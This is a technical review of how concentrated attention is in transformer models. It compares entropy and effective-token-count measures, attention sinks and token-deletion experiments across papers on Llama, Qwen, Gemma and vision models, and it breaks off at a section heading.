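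Each English–German translation model was trained three times with different random seeds, and the table gives the number of runs that failed. "Post-LN" models apply layer normalisation after each block. DeepNorm rescales skip connections so that very deep models can train.

| Encoder and decoder layers | Post-LN | Post-LN with σReparam | DeepNorm | DeepNorm with σReparam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 + 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
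| 18 + 18 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 50 + 50 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 + 100 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 |

σReparam made training much more reliable, but the deepest post-LN model still failed to train. It also lowered translation quality. At 50 + 50 layers, DeepNorm scored 29.2 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations, and 28.3 with σReparam added. At 100 + 100 layers, the one DeepNorm run that succeeded scored 29.2, compared with an average of 28.0 for the three runs with σReparam.

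Attention entropy still declined throughout training in the stable σReparam image models, though it stayed higher and changed smoothly. A falling effective token count is therefore not a warning sign in itself. Zhai and colleagues also tried removing γ, so that every spectral norm was fixed at 1. Training was stable, but accuracy was only 69.8 per cent. This restriction applied to all the linear layers, so we can't tell how much of the lost accuracy came from attention.

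### Whether collapse causes the instability

Zhai and colleagues also deliberately lowered entropy. They trained a vision transformer on ImageNet-1k for 100 epochs and, at a chosen epoch, multiplied the logits in every layer by ten. When they did this at epoch 10, during warm-up, entropy in the first layer fell to nearly zero and training became unstable. When they did it at epoch 50, entropy fell less and the model recovered, but it ended up less accurate than a model trained without this change.

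They measured the sharpness of the loss, which is its largest curvature in any direction, after each epoch. In theory, an optimiser's steps overshoot further and further once sharpness exceeds a threshold, which for their optimiser is about 38 divided by the learning rate. Sharpness crossed this threshold after the early intervention but not after the later one. They also varied the size of the change at epoch 10. Multiplying the logits by more than about 6.7 caused a collapse and pushed sharpness over the threshold, whereas after smaller increases entropy fell moderately and then recovered.

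The experiment shows that a sudden change that lowers entropy can destabilise a model that was training well, but not that the low entropy itself is the cause. Multiplying the logits by ten also makes them ten times as sensitive to any change in the query and key weights, which could raise the sharpness by itself. Giorlandino and Goldt's TinyStories runs, which failed when the initial query and key weights were large, have the same ambiguity because they also changed entropy by changing the size of the logits.

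σReparam changes how every matrix in the model trains, so its benefit may not come from attention entropy specifically. Zhai and colleagues found that models performed about as well whether σReparam was applied to the query and key matrices, to other layers, or to both.

Causation could also run the other way, with a diverging model's weights growing quickly and concentrating its attention. Zhai and colleagues concluded that it is unclear whether the relationship is causal. I don't think the evidence supports a stronger conclusion about entropy itself, but large, fast-growing logits are a plausible cause of both the concentrated attention and the divergence.

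Concentration can also have opposite effects on gradients. In the model of Tarzanagh and colleagues, gradients vanish once one token has nearly all the weight, so training slows down. Zhai and colleagues instead saw large gradients during entropy collapse. This may be because the gradient passed back to the token vectors is multiplied by the key-query matrix. If that matrix is large and two tokens still split the attention, a small change in a token's vector can shift the attention from one to the other. Average entropy alone doesn't distinguish this case from one in which the attention stays on the same token.

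### Training recipes that produce concentrated heads

Low entropy in individual heads is compatible with stable training and better accuracy. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, trained small vision transformers with 2.4 million parameters and 64 heads in total. They kept the architecture and optimiser fixed and varied three techniques:

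- CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes their labels accordingly.
- AutoAugment applies learned combinations of distortions and colour changes.
- Label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain.

They tested all eight combinations on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes. For each head, they computed normalised entropy on the same 5,000 test images, leaving out the classification token and rescaling the remaining weights to sum to 1. With 64 patches, a normalised entropy of h corresponds to an entropy count of 64^h. The last column gives this count for the most concentrated head.

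| Techniques | Test accuracy (per cent) | Lowest normalised entropy of any head | Entropy count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.5 | 0.551 | 9.9 |
| Label smoothing | 49.2 | 0.635 | 14.0 |
| AutoAugment | 55.2 | 0.763 | 23.9 |
| AutoAugment and label smoothing | 55.6 | 0.644 | 14.6 |
| CutMix | 55.1 | 0.096 | 1.5 |
| CutMix and label smoothing | 55.1 | 0.106 | 1.6 |
| CutMix and AutoAugment | 60.3 | 0.054 | 1.3 |
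| All three | 63.4 | 0.047 | 1.2 |

Every model trained with CutMix had at least one head that attended to fewer than two patches on average, and no model trained without it had a head nearly as concentrated. AutoAugment alone improved accuracy as much as CutMix alone, but the most concentrated head in the AutoAugment model was far more diffuse, so concentration and accuracy can change independently.

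The most diffuse head had a normalised entropy between 0.94 and 0.99 in all eight models, so CutMix did not concentrate attention everywhere. It mainly affected the early layers, where heads attended to nearby patches. Averages can hide a change like this. If one of 64 heads falls from 0.551 to 0.047 and the rest stay the same, the mean falls by only 0.008.

Santiago Toledo and Martínez suggest that CutMix forces a model to classify images from parts of them, which rewards heads that extract local detail. They did not test this explanation directly, and they trained each model with a single random seed. They also stopped each run when validation accuracy stopped improving, so a model that overfit more slowly could train longer and have more time to concentrate its attention. However, AutoAugment should also slow overfitting, and it did not produce concentrated heads without CutMix.

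The measurements cover only the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. They allow a comparison of the results of different training recipes, but don't show when the concentrated heads appeared or whether the entropy fell suddenly or gradually.

### Four kinds of attention in a language model

*Integral Transformer* (Kobyzev, Ghaddar and colleagues, 2025) compared four kinds of attention in language models with 125 million parameters, each trained from scratch on 28 billion tokens. Standard attention applies a softmax to the logits. Cog attention applies the softmax to the absolute values of the logits, then gives each weight the sign of its logit. Differential attention subtracts one softmax from another. Integral attention, the paper's proposal, averages several sets of logits before applying a single softmax. The three alternatives replaced standard attention only in the upper half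 of the layers.

Entropy was measured in the finished models, using the attention weights of the last token in each of 1,600 test texts. Accuracy is the average over eight tests of reasoning and knowledge.

| Attention | Entropy | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Lowest | 39.8 |
| Integral | Intermediate in most layers | 41.2 |
| Differential | Highest, about equal to Cog | 40.5 |
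| Cog | Highest, about equal to Differential | 40.3 |

Kobyzev and colleagues conclude that an intermediate entropy seems most beneficial. This is weak evidence that a particular level of concentration is best, because there are only four models, the accuracy gaps are small, and the models differ in more than entropy. At 1.2 billion parameters, integral attention again scored highest (48.9, against 47.6 for differential and 47.2 for standard attention), but the entropy comparison covers only the smaller models.

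The benefit of spreading attention out also depended on which layers were changed. In a separate comparison, integral attention scored 40.6 when it was used in the upper half of the layers and 39.0, below the standard model, when it was used in the lower half.

Entropy is also hard to compare across these variants because cog and differential attention can produce negative weights, for which Shannon entropy is undefined. Any comparison therefore depends on how the weights are converted to a distribution. N2 can be computed from the weights' absolute values, but it then counts a token that the head subtracts the same way as one that it adds. The standard model also gave much of its attention to punctuation and special tokens such as the start-of-text marker, and its low entropy may reflect this more than a sharper selection of informative words.

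### Reinforcement learning for reasoning

Training often continues after a language model has learned to predict text, for example with reinforcement learning for reasoning. In this stage, the model writes several solutions to a problem, and an automatic check rewards those with the right final answer. In *Not All Tokens Learn Alike*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured attention entropy during this stage in Qwen3-8B-Base, a model with about 8 billion parameters.

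For each token the model wrote, they averaged the attention maps of all heads in layer 20 and computed the entropy of the result. Later tokens can attend to more text, so they compared four versions of the measure:

- Raw entropy makes no correction for length.
- Normalised entropy divides by the logarithm of the number of visible tokens.
- Top-k entropy keeps only the k largest weights and rescales them to sum to 1.
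- Fixed-position entropy keeps only the first 256 visible positions and rescales their weights.

Each of these corrections has a drawback. Normalised entropy falls as the text grows, even if attention stays spread over the same number of tokens. Top-k entropy ignores the small weights outside the top k. The fixed-position version holds T constant, but it covers the start of the prompt and can miss most of the solution the model is writing.

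Li and colleagues called the 20 per cent of tokens with the lowest normalised entropy in each solution "anchors" and the 20 per cent with the highest "explorers". The two groups remained clearly separated during training, even as their average entropies drifted, and the same pattern appeared with the other three versions. They acknowledge that some separation is inevitable because they ranked the tokens again at each step, but they found that training did not eliminate the differences between tokens.

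They then trained models on only some of the tokens. The scores are averages over four mathematics benchmarks.

| Tokens used for training | Average accuracy (per cent) |
|---|---|
| All | 34.4 |
| Random 20 per cent | 33.7 |
| Anchors only | 31.7 |
| Explorers only, all runs | 22.1 |
| All, with weights shifting from low to high entropy | 37.2 |

Five of eight explorer-only runs collapsed into very short answers, unstable lengths or degenerate reasoning. The other three averaged 35.8, slightly above training on all tokens, but this average is biased upward because it leaves out the failed runs. The best approach kept every token and gave more weight to low-entropy tokens early in training and to high-entropy tokens later. The reverse order scored almost as well on average (36.9) but much worse on AIME, a difficult maths competition (3.8 per cent, compared with 9.8 per cent).

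Position in the text does not explain these results. Training on only the first 20 per cent of each solution failed almost completely, and training on the last 20 per cent did clearly worse than training on all tokens. Attention entropy correlated only weakly (−0.19) with the model's uncertainty about the next token.

Li and colleagues found instability with high entropy, whereas Zhai and colleagues found it with low entropy. The findings are compatible because Zhai and colleagues followed a model whose attention became concentrated, while Li and colleagues chose which tokens contribute to the updates. A token with diffuse attention can produce an erratic update even if the model's overall entropy is healthy.

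Li and colleagues averaged the heads' attention maps first, so a token can also count as an explorer when each head concentrates on a different token.

### How to track the count

A training study that avoids these problems needs to keep the inputs, the number of visible tokens and the method of averaging the same throughout. For a language model, one could proceed as follows:

1. Choose a fixed set of evaluation texts that the model doesn't train on, and use exactly the same texts at every checkpoint. Switch off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. The 5,000 shared images of Santiago Toledo and Martínez are a good model for this step.

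2. Save checkpoints often at the start of training and around any sudden change in the loss. If the count and the loss both change between two checkpoints, the data can't show which changed first.

3. Fix T by measuring the same query positions each time, for example positions 256, 1,024 and 4,096. Keep their results separate. Mixing them would combine changes in the head with differences in the number of visible tokens.

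4. Compute N2 for every head, query and text before averaging anything. With 144 heads, 1,000 texts and three positions, this gives 432,000 counts per checkpoint, which take up less than 2 megabytes. Record N1, the largest weight and the standard deviation of the logits at the same time, since they help explain a change in N2.

5. For each head, report the median count and the 10th and 90th percentiles over texts. Then show the distribution over heads in each layer.

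6. Repeat the calculation without the first token, which is often an attention sink. Remove it, rescale the remaining weights to sum to 1, and compute N2 again. Report the removed weight as well.

7. Train with several random seeds, and compare the spread between seeds with the change over training.

The sixth step can completely change the interpretation. If the first token has weight a and the other tokens have an effective count of M after rescaling, then

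1/N2 = a² + (1 − a)²/M

Suppose M stays at 50 while the first token's weight rises from 0.2 to 0.7. N2 falls from 18.9 to 2.03, although the head has only moved weight to the first token and spreads its remaining attention exactly as before. A reader who saw only a plot of N2 could wrongly conclude that the head had learned to select a few relevant words.

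## Measurements in trained models

Few papers report the effective count N2 for a trained language model. Wang and colleagues come closest. They computed it for individual heads of Llama-3-8B, a Meta language model with about 8 billion parameters, using 1,024 samples from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. They define the count for the last token's query, so T is the full input length, and they include the first token.

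Their paper shows effective counts for two of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B. Head 13 in layer 0, the first layer, has an effective count of a few hundred tokens, which grows roughly in proportion to input length. Head 17 in layer 29 stays at about 1 to 2 tokens at every length. These two heads serve as contrasting examples, so they show that the range is wide but not how many heads lie near either end.

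The low count in layer 29 is not enough to determine what that head does. A count below 2 means one token receives more than half of the attention, but that token could be the preceding word, a name from much earlier in the text, or the first token.

### Why heads need different counts

Wang and colleagues distinguish heads that retrieve a specific token from heads that aggregate information from the whole input. They argue that retrieval requires a low, constant effective token count, while aggregation requires a high count that grows.

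In retrieval, suppose a head has an effective count of N, and irrelevant tokens added to the input then take a share p of its attention. The head's new output is 1 − p times the old output plus p times the attention-weighted average of the added tokens' value vectors. If p is small, the output hardly changes.

The count can reveal whether p is small. Let M be the effective count of the added tokens alone, after rescaling their weights to sum to 1. The new sum of squares is

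(1 − p)²/N + p²/M

If M is at least N, the new count is at least N/(1 − 2p(1 − p)), so the count has risen by at least a fraction 2p(1 − p). If the added tokens receive no more than half of the attention, this fraction is at least p, so a 5 per cent rise in the count means that they receive at most 5 per cent of the attention.

Wang and colleagues state a similar theorem for every positive order q. For N2, it bounds the change in the output by a constant times the relative rise in the count. The theorem is false as stated because it omits the condition that the original tokens keep most of the attention. If a head has one visible token with a logit of 0 and a second token with a logit of 10 is added, the count rises only from 1 to 1.0001, but the output becomes almost entirely the new token's value vector.

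Even with the missing condition, the theorem shows only that a steady count is enough to keep the output stable, not that it is necessary. Duplicating the whole input, as in the cloning example, doubles N2 but leaves the output unchanged. The requirement for a low count comes from the task, not the theorem. Reproducing one token's value vector normally takes a weight close to 1 on that token, and a weight of 0.9 already keeps N2 below 1.24.

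For aggregation, Wang and colleagues suppose that the ideal weights follow a fixed profile along the input, such as equal weights everywhere or more weight towards the end, with no part of the profile at zero. They measure how far the actual weights are from the ideal ones by the Rényi divergence. If the ideal weights are equal, the order-2 divergence is ln(T/N2), so keeping it below ε requires

N2 ≥ T exp(−ε)

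With 10,000 tokens and a tolerance of 0.1, the count must be at least 9,048. For other profiles, this minimum changes by a constant factor that depends only on the profile, so it still grows in proportion to T.

This is a requirement on the attention weights, not on the head's output. When a good estimate of the average is enough, a head could attend to 100 tokens at random positions. If the tokens' values are independent, the estimate's standard error is a tenth of the values' standard deviation, however long the input is.

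The right count can be 2 for one head and 2,000 for another. Wang and colleagues therefore let each head learn how strongly to scale its logits with length. When they used this method to extend a trained model to longer inputs, small counts stayed roughly the same and large counts grew.

The learned corrections for length were mostly mild. In models that they trained from scratch, the factor multiplying the logits grows with length L as

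[ln(1 + L/L_ref)]^γ

where L_ref is a fixed reference length. The exponent γ was largest in the first layer and settled at around 0.1 in later ones. With an exponent of 0.1, going from L_ref to 16 times that length raises the factor by only 15 per cent.

### What attention sinks do to the count

*Contribution Weights* reports how much attention the first token, which often acts as an attention sink, receives on FineWeb-Edu text, averaged over all layers, heads and queries. The share is 0.632 for a Llama model with 1 billion parameters and 0.708 for Llama-3.1-8B. (The table gives the 3-billion-parameter model exactly the same three figures as the 8-billion one, which may be a copying error.)

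These averages put an upper limit on the harmonic mean of N2. For each query, the sum of squared weights is at least the square of the first token's weight. The average of those squares is at least the square of the average weight, which is 0.708² = 0.501 for Llama-3.1-8B. The harmonic mean of N2 over all heads and queries is therefore at most 2.0 in Llama-3.1-8B and at most 2.5 in the smaller model. Some heads can still have counts in the hundreds, because large counts barely affect a harmonic mean.

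In the earlier example, leaving out the weight of 0.7 would raise the count from 2.04 to 999. *Contribution Weights* measures the effect of such an omission in real models, using entropy instead of N2. It also compares attention weights with two measures that take value vectors into account.

Value-weighted attention multiplies a token's attention weight by the length of its value vector. The contribution weight also depends on direction:

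contribution of token j = s_j × (length of v_j / length of o) × cos(v_j, o)

Here v_j is the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and o is the combined output of all heads in the layer. Contributions sum to 1 over all heads and tokens in the layer. A token has a negative contribution if v_j points against o, so the entropy calculation uses absolute values and rescales them to sum to 1 for each head and query.

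The paper averages the entropy over the query positions in a text, then over all heads and layers, so the N1 columns below are geometric means.

| Model size | Weights | Entropy with first token | N1 | Entropy without first token | N1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | Attention | 1.40 | 4.1 | 2.42 | 11.2 |
| 1 billion | Value-weighted | 2.15 | 8.6 | 2.39 | 10.9 |
| 1 billion | Contribution | 1.71 | 5.5 | 2.14 | 8.5 |
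| 3 billion | Attention | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.54 | 12.7 |
| 3 billion | Value-weighted | 2.22 | 9.2 | 2.51 | 12.3 |
| 3 billion | Contribution | 1.72 | 5.6 | 2.20 | 9.0 |
| 8 billion | Attention | 1.21 | 3.4 | 2.61 | 13.6 |
| 8 billion | Value-weighted | 2.30 | 10.0 | 2.58 | 13.2 |
| 8 billion | Contribution | 1.79 | 6.0 | 2.27 | 9.7 |

Excluding the first token raises the largest model's effective token count from 3.4 to 13.6. It also makes attention look more diffuse in the 8-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, reversing the result obtained with that token included.

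Value-weighting has a similar effect to leaving out the first token, because that token's value vector is short. In Llama-3.1-8B, the first token's average share falls from 0.708 of the attention to 0.159 of the value-weighted attention, and its average contribution is 0.142. Among the remaining tokens, the lengths of the value vectors only reduce the count from 13.6 to 13.2, but their directions reduce it to 9.7.

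The entropy figures are roughly consistent with the first token's average weight. If that token has weight a and the rescaled weights of the others have entropy H′, the total entropy is

−a ln a − (1 − a) ln(1 − a) + (1 − a)H′

Setting a to 0.708 and H′ to 2.61 gives 1.37, compared with the measured 1.21. Some gap is expected because a varies between heads and the first two terms are smaller when a is close to 0 or 1.

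I think *Contribution Weights* goes too far in describing the higher figure as the true spread of attention over the other tokens. When a query gives the first token 0.99 of its attention, the method rescales the remaining 0.01 to sum to 1, so the query counts as much in the average as one that gives that token none. Weighting each query's entropy by 1 − a would avoid this. The paper also doesn't give the number or length of the texts used to measure these entropies, and longer texts allow higher entropy.

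In a regression on Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone account for 45 per cent of the variance in contribution weights for tokens after the first, and attention multiplied by the cosine accounts for 83 per cent. For the first token, attention accounts for only 8 per cent. Its contribution depends mainly on the length and direction of its value vector, so a count based on attention is especially misleading when this token dominates.

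Removing only the first token may not be enough in other models, since Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-7B have several sinks. *Contribution Weights* identifies them as tokens whose vectors have a cosine similarity above 0.95 with that of the start-of-text marker. The same rule could be used to exclude tokens when measuring N2.

### Why sinks arise

One reason for sinks is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to 1 even when no visible token is relevant. If the head puts its spare attention on a token with a short value vector, it adds very little to the model's calculations. Several earlier studies reviewed in *Contribution Weights* therefore explain sinks as a way of switching a head off.

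Other studies treat the sink as a bias term, a nearly constant vector that the head can add regardless of the text. Another explanation is that sinks limit how much information positions exchange. Averaging over many tokens makes their vectors more alike, as Giorlandino and Goldt's theory predicts, and attending to a sink instead would help keep them distinct. These explanations are compatible, since a head that adds almost nothing to a token's vector also mixes in almost no information from other tokens.

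The first token is a convenient choice because it is the only token that every query in a language model can attend to. It also stands out in the early layers because its first-layer output is not averaged across tokens, as the outputs at later positions are.

*Contribution Weights* argues that sinks do more than absorb attention. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of tokens other than the first have a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with one another, so they add up along a shared direction when a head gives many of them small weights. The first token's value vector has a cosine similarity of about −0.2 with theirs, so the sink partly cancels this sum.

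Because of this cancellation, a head's output can be shortest when the sink has less than all of the attention. For example, if the average value vector of the other tokens has length 1, the sink's has length 0.3, and the cosine between them is −0.2, the output is shortest when the sink's weight is 0.88. These lengths are illustrative, but the paper finds the same pattern in the model.

One experiment scaled down the first token's value vector in layers 2 to 30, using 128 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, rose steadily as the vector shrank towards zero. The model therefore relies on this vector, so the sink is more than a place to put spare attention.

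The evidence for cancellation is good, but the experiment doesn't show what the vector is for. Removing the sink would also raise perplexity if it were a bias term that later layers had learned to expect. The paper also reports that, without the sink's vector, weak head outputs point in the same general direction as the other tokens' value vectors. But that must be approximately true, because the remaining output is a weighted sum of those vectors.

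### How the count grows with length

The count grows roughly linearly with input length in one of the two Llama-3-8B heads and stays constant in the other. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, a study of why language models lose track during long step-by-step puzzles, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) assume a pattern in between, in which each head puts 95 per cent of its attention on a number of tokens that grows at most like the square root of the input length. Under square-root growth, this top-mass count quadruples when the input grows from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens.

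Guo and colleagues call the square root a tractable summary rather than an exact law. They cite attention sinks and the limited influence of individual tokens in long inputs as reasons to expect growth slower than linear, but neither reason implies an exponent of one half.

The layer-0 head of Llama-3-8B contradicts the square-root assumption, at least over the lengths that Wang and colleagues tested. It takes at least 0.95² × N2 tokens (about 0.9 × N2) to hold 95 per cent of the attention, so if N2 grows linearly with length, this top-mass count must grow at least linearly too. A square root may still describe many other heads.

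Averaging over heads can also produce square-root growth that no individual head shows. If half the heads have a constant count and half have a count proportional to T, the geometric mean of their counts grows like √T. A fitted exponent should therefore be reported alongside the results for each head.

Guo and colleagues report a measured entropy increase of 0.023 bits per reasoning step, from a typical level of 4.2 bits. Over 30 steps, this raises the entropy count from about 18 tokens to about 30. Each step also adds text, so the increase may come from longer inputs, harder tracking, or both. They estimate that it accounts for only about 11 per cent of the error growth their model requires.

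### Attention to image patches

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Pathology Vision-Language Models Truly See Pathology?*, studied models that answer questions about microscope images of tissue. For each image, they measured the attention from the words naming a feature, such as a type of gland or tumour, to the image patches. In every model they tested, the entropy count of this attention was more than 90% of its maximum, the number of patches.

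But they averaged the attention maps over all heads and the middle third of the layers before computing the count, and then combined the words in a phrase by taking the largest value at each patch. Averaging first can greatly inflate the count. LLaVA-1.5-7B, one of the models they used, divides an image into 576 patches and has 32 layers with 32 heads each. The middle third contains 11 layers, so the average combines 352 maps. Even for a single word, the averaged map could have a count of 518 patches, or 90 per cent of the image, when a typical map has a count of only 1.5.

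A ratio of 0.9 is also compatible with clear differences between patches. If the weights were lognormal, the most attended fifth of patches would receive about 35 per cent of the attention. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the most attended fifth of each image matched the region experts had marked. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, that fifth covered 71.6 per cent of the marked region on their larger test set, compared with the 20 per cent expected from a randomly placed area of the same size.

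A general tendency to attend to certain parts of an image could explain some of this overlap. The models' attention maps stayed highly correlated when the researchers asked about a different feature in the same image, which suggests that much of the pattern did not depend on the question.

The ratio also did not reflect a substantial difference between Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Patho-R1-7B, a version further trained on pathology. Both models had ratios above 0.9, but Patho-R1-7B's most attended fifth covered only 55.9 per cent of the marked region.

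Zhang and colleagues describe the attention as close to uniform in their main text, but caution in their appendix that a high ratio alone does not show that a model fails to locate what it is asked about. They explain that softmax naturally spreads attention over related visual features. They use the ratio only to compare models on the same images, and conclude that training on pathology did not make attention measurably more selective. Because of how they averaged the maps, that comparison is also safer than any claim about how widely a single head spreads its attention.

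### Comparing the measurements

In *On the Distribution, Sparsity, and Inference-time Quantization of Attention Values in Transformers*, Ji, Jain and colleagues (2021) counted how many of the largest weights add up to half of the attention in BERT and RoBERTa, two early language models. Most heads needed fewer than ten on average. In RoBERTa's first layer, seven of the twelve heads needed more than ten. The number was lower in the middle layers and rose again in the last two.

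These figures are mainly of historical interest. BERT and RoBERTa process text in both directions and are much smaller than current language models. Some of their heads also put a lot of attention on punctuation and special tokens, as Kobyzev and colleagues' standard model did.

| Model | Measure | Queries | First token | Averaging | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | N2 | Last token | Included | Separate heads | Near 1 to 2 in one head, a few hundred in another |
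| Llama-3.1-8B | N1 | All positions | Included | Geometric mean over heads, layers and queries | 3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | N1 | All positions | Excluded | Geometric mean over heads, layers and queries | 13.6 |
| Pathology models | N1 divided by the number of patches | Words naming a feature | Not applicable (image patches only) | Maps averaged before the count | Above 0.9 |
| BERT and RoBERTa | Top-mass count for 50 per cent | All positions | Included | Mean for each head | Below 10 in most heads |

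Figures from the same table in *Contribution Weights* are the safest to compare, because they differ only in the model, the type of weight or the treatment of the first token. A figure from one paper can sometimes be used to bound a figure from another. For example, N2 never exceeds N1 for the same weights, so the geometric mean of N2 in Llama-3.1-8B is at most 3.4 with the first token and at most 13.6 without it.

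The average entropy of 1.21 also limits how common very diffuse heads can be. An entropy count of 300 requires an entropy of 5.7, so at most 21 per cent of head-query pairs can reach it. The layer-0 head that Wang and colleagues measured is therefore probably unusual, although their model is a slightly earlier version and their texts may have had different lengths.

The number of tokens needed to reach half the attention also limits N2, which can be at most four times as large. If a RoBERTa head needs fewer than ten tokens on average, its mean N2 is below 40. This doesn't establish whether RoBERTa's attention is more or less concentrated than Llama's. If the first token has more than half of the attention, as it often does in Llama, Ji and colleagues' count is 1 regardless of how the rest is spread.

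The pathology ratio can't be compared with any of these counts, because it comes from averaged maps and measures a share of image patches. The entropies also differ in units. Guo and colleagues report entropy in bits, so their 4.2 corresponds to about 18 tokens. Treating it as a natural-logarithm entropy, like those for the Llama models in the table, would give 67.

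## Experiments that delete tokens with low attention

A direct way to find out how many tokens a model needs is to restrict each head to the tokens with the largest attention weights and measure how much worse the model's predictions become.

### How the deletion test works

In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov, Burtsev and State chose a number N and changed how a trained language model computes attention at every query, head and layer:

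1. Compute the attention weights as usual.
2. Keep the N largest weights unchanged and set the rest to zero.
3. Add up the value vectors using these weights, and pass the result to the rest of the model.

For each query, each head keeps the N tokens with the highest attention, which it computes from vectors that deletions in earlier layers have already changed. A query that can attend to N tokens or fewer keeps all of them. The model gets no further training to adapt to the deletions.

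The deletion count is the smallest N that keeps the average loss within a chosen tolerance of the full model's loss. Mudarisov and colleagues searched for it by trying powers of two and then narrowing the range. The loss doesn't always fall as N rises, so a smaller N that they didn't try might also meet the tolerance.

The researchers tested nine models on 50 documents from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, and 50 from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The table gives the deletion counts for windows of 1,024 tokens, with tolerances of 1, 5 and 10 per cent.

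| Model | OpenWebText, 1% | 5% | 10% | WikiText-103, 1% | 5% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99 | 39 | 24 | 108 | 42 | 26 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 33 | 21 | 63 | 31 | 21 |
| Gemma-7B | 283 | 226 | 206 | 253 | 195 | 173 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | 12 | 7 | not tested | 12 | 7 |
| Llama-2-7B | 191 | 85 | 59 | 234 | 101 | 65 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 61 | 18 | 10 | 65 | 19 | 10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 16 | 10 | 71 | 20 | 11 |
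| Mistral-7B | 51 | 14 | 10 | 51 | 16 | 10 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 105 | 32 | 16 | 119 | 40 | 22 |

Most of these models can lose the great majority of their attention weights with only a moderate rise in loss. But a 5 per cent rise is not negligible. At a loss of 2.5 nats (natural-log units) per token, it adds 0.125 nats and raises perplexity by 13 per cent. For Llama-3-8B on web pages, tightening the tolerance from 5 to 1 per cent raises the count from 16 to 60.

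These counts are hard to reconcile with a literal reading of N2. In Llama-3.1-8B, a slightly later version of Llama-3-8B, the geometric mean of N2 is at most 3.4 with the first token included. Llama-3-8B's deletion count at 1 per cent is more than 17 times as large. Without the first token, the mean is at most 13.6, which is close to the deletion count at 5 per cent, but the two would not match at another tolerance.

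Keeping N random tokens raised the loss much more than keeping the N tokens with the largest attention weights. Ranking tokens by attention weight times the length of the value vector, instead of by weight alone, made a clear difference only for Llama-2-7B, where it lowered the 5 per cent count from 85 to 60 on web pages.

Mudarisov and colleagues also checked whether the kept tokens form a distinct group by measuring how far each token's weighted value vector lies from the sum of the kept tokens' vectors. Sets of the top-weighted tokens were more distinct than random sets. But clearer separation often came with a larger rise in loss, so it does not show that a set is large enough.

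### One limit for very different heads

The deletion count applies the same N to every head, so a few sensitive heads can determine it. To look for such heads, Mudarisov and colleagues restricted one layer at a time. In Gemma-7B, restricting only the first layer to 128 tokens raised the loss by 70.9 per cent. Restricting one head in that layer raised it by 62.1 per cent in a test on fewer documents.

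Keeping only 16 tokens in the most sensitive layer of Qwen-2.5-7B raised the loss by just 1.86 per cent, and keeping 8 in the most sensitive layer of Mistral-7B raised it by 0.33 per cent. Gemma-7B's count of 226 is therefore weak evidence about a typical Gemma head. Gemma-2-9B, a later model from the same family, needs only 12 tokens at the same tolerance, so neither model family nor size explains the high count.

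The result also depends on which predictions are scored. When Gemma-7B keeps 226 tokens, the first 226 positions of a 1,024-token window are unaffected, which lowers the average damage. In a separate experiment that scored only the last 128 tokens of the window, the count for Llama-3-8B was 32, compared with 17 when every position was scored.

### Longer inputs

To see how the count changes with context length, Mudarisov and colleagues gave the models 256 to 2,048 tokens of the same documents and always scored the same last 128 tokens. Three models have complete results, shown here for a 5 per cent tolerance.

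| Model | Documents | 256 tokens | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | OpenWebText | 16 | 31 | 43 | 78 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | WikiText-103 | 17 | 31 | 45 | 70 |
| Gemma-7B | OpenWebText | 76 | 150 | 280 | 504 |
| Gemma-7B | WikiText-103 | 71 | 137 | 244 | 423 |
| Llama-3-8B | OpenWebText | 10 | 17 | 32 | 57 |
| Llama-3-8B | WikiText-103 | 10 | 18 | 34 | 66 |

A text eight times as long requires between 4.1 and 6.6 times as many tokens. The required share of the text falls, but growth in the count won't necessarily keep slowing. The last row equals exactly 2 + T/32, so its count grows linearly. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, however, the count for Llama-3-8B on WikiText-103 grows from 24 to 241, faster than the length of the text.

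Dilution is one possible reason for this growth. Another is that the extra text gave the models more useful information. The full models' loss on the 128 scored tokens fell by about 0.3 nats as the text grew from 256 to 2,048 tokens.

A second experiment kept the necessary information fixed. It used a task from BABILong, a benchmark that hides simple facts in long, unrelated text. In this task, one fact determines the answer, which is one of six places, such as the kitchen or the garden. Mudarisov and colleagues asked the same 100 questions with different amounts of background text and allowed the loss on the answer to rise by 0.10 nats.

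| Model | No background | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 64 | 256 | none found up to 256 |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 128 | 256 | 316 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 32 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
| Gemma-7B | 64 | 256 | none found up to 256 | 760 |

Averaged over the four models, the number of other tokens that received more attention than a token of the fact rose about 50-fold as the background grew from zero to 4,000 tokens. The fact's total attention weight fell to 43.5% of its original value.

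This happened even though each background token became less likely to outrank the fact. In Llama-3-8B, that probability fell from 0.443 to 0.172, but there were about 110 times as many competitors. If K tokens are necessary and each of the other T − K tokens has probability p of outranking the weakest of them, the expected number of tokens to keep is

K + (T − K) × p

With K = 5 and p = 0.05, this is 55 for 1,000 tokens and 205 for 4,000, although the model needs the same five tokens both times.

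Competition can't be the whole explanation. The number of tokens outranking the fact rose almost as much in Qwen-2.5-7B as in Gemma-7B, but Qwen's deletion count only doubled. The full models also answered less accurately with more background (Qwen-2.5-7B lost 23 percentage points), so the later counts are based on preserving a lower accuracy.

### How much deletion changes a head's output

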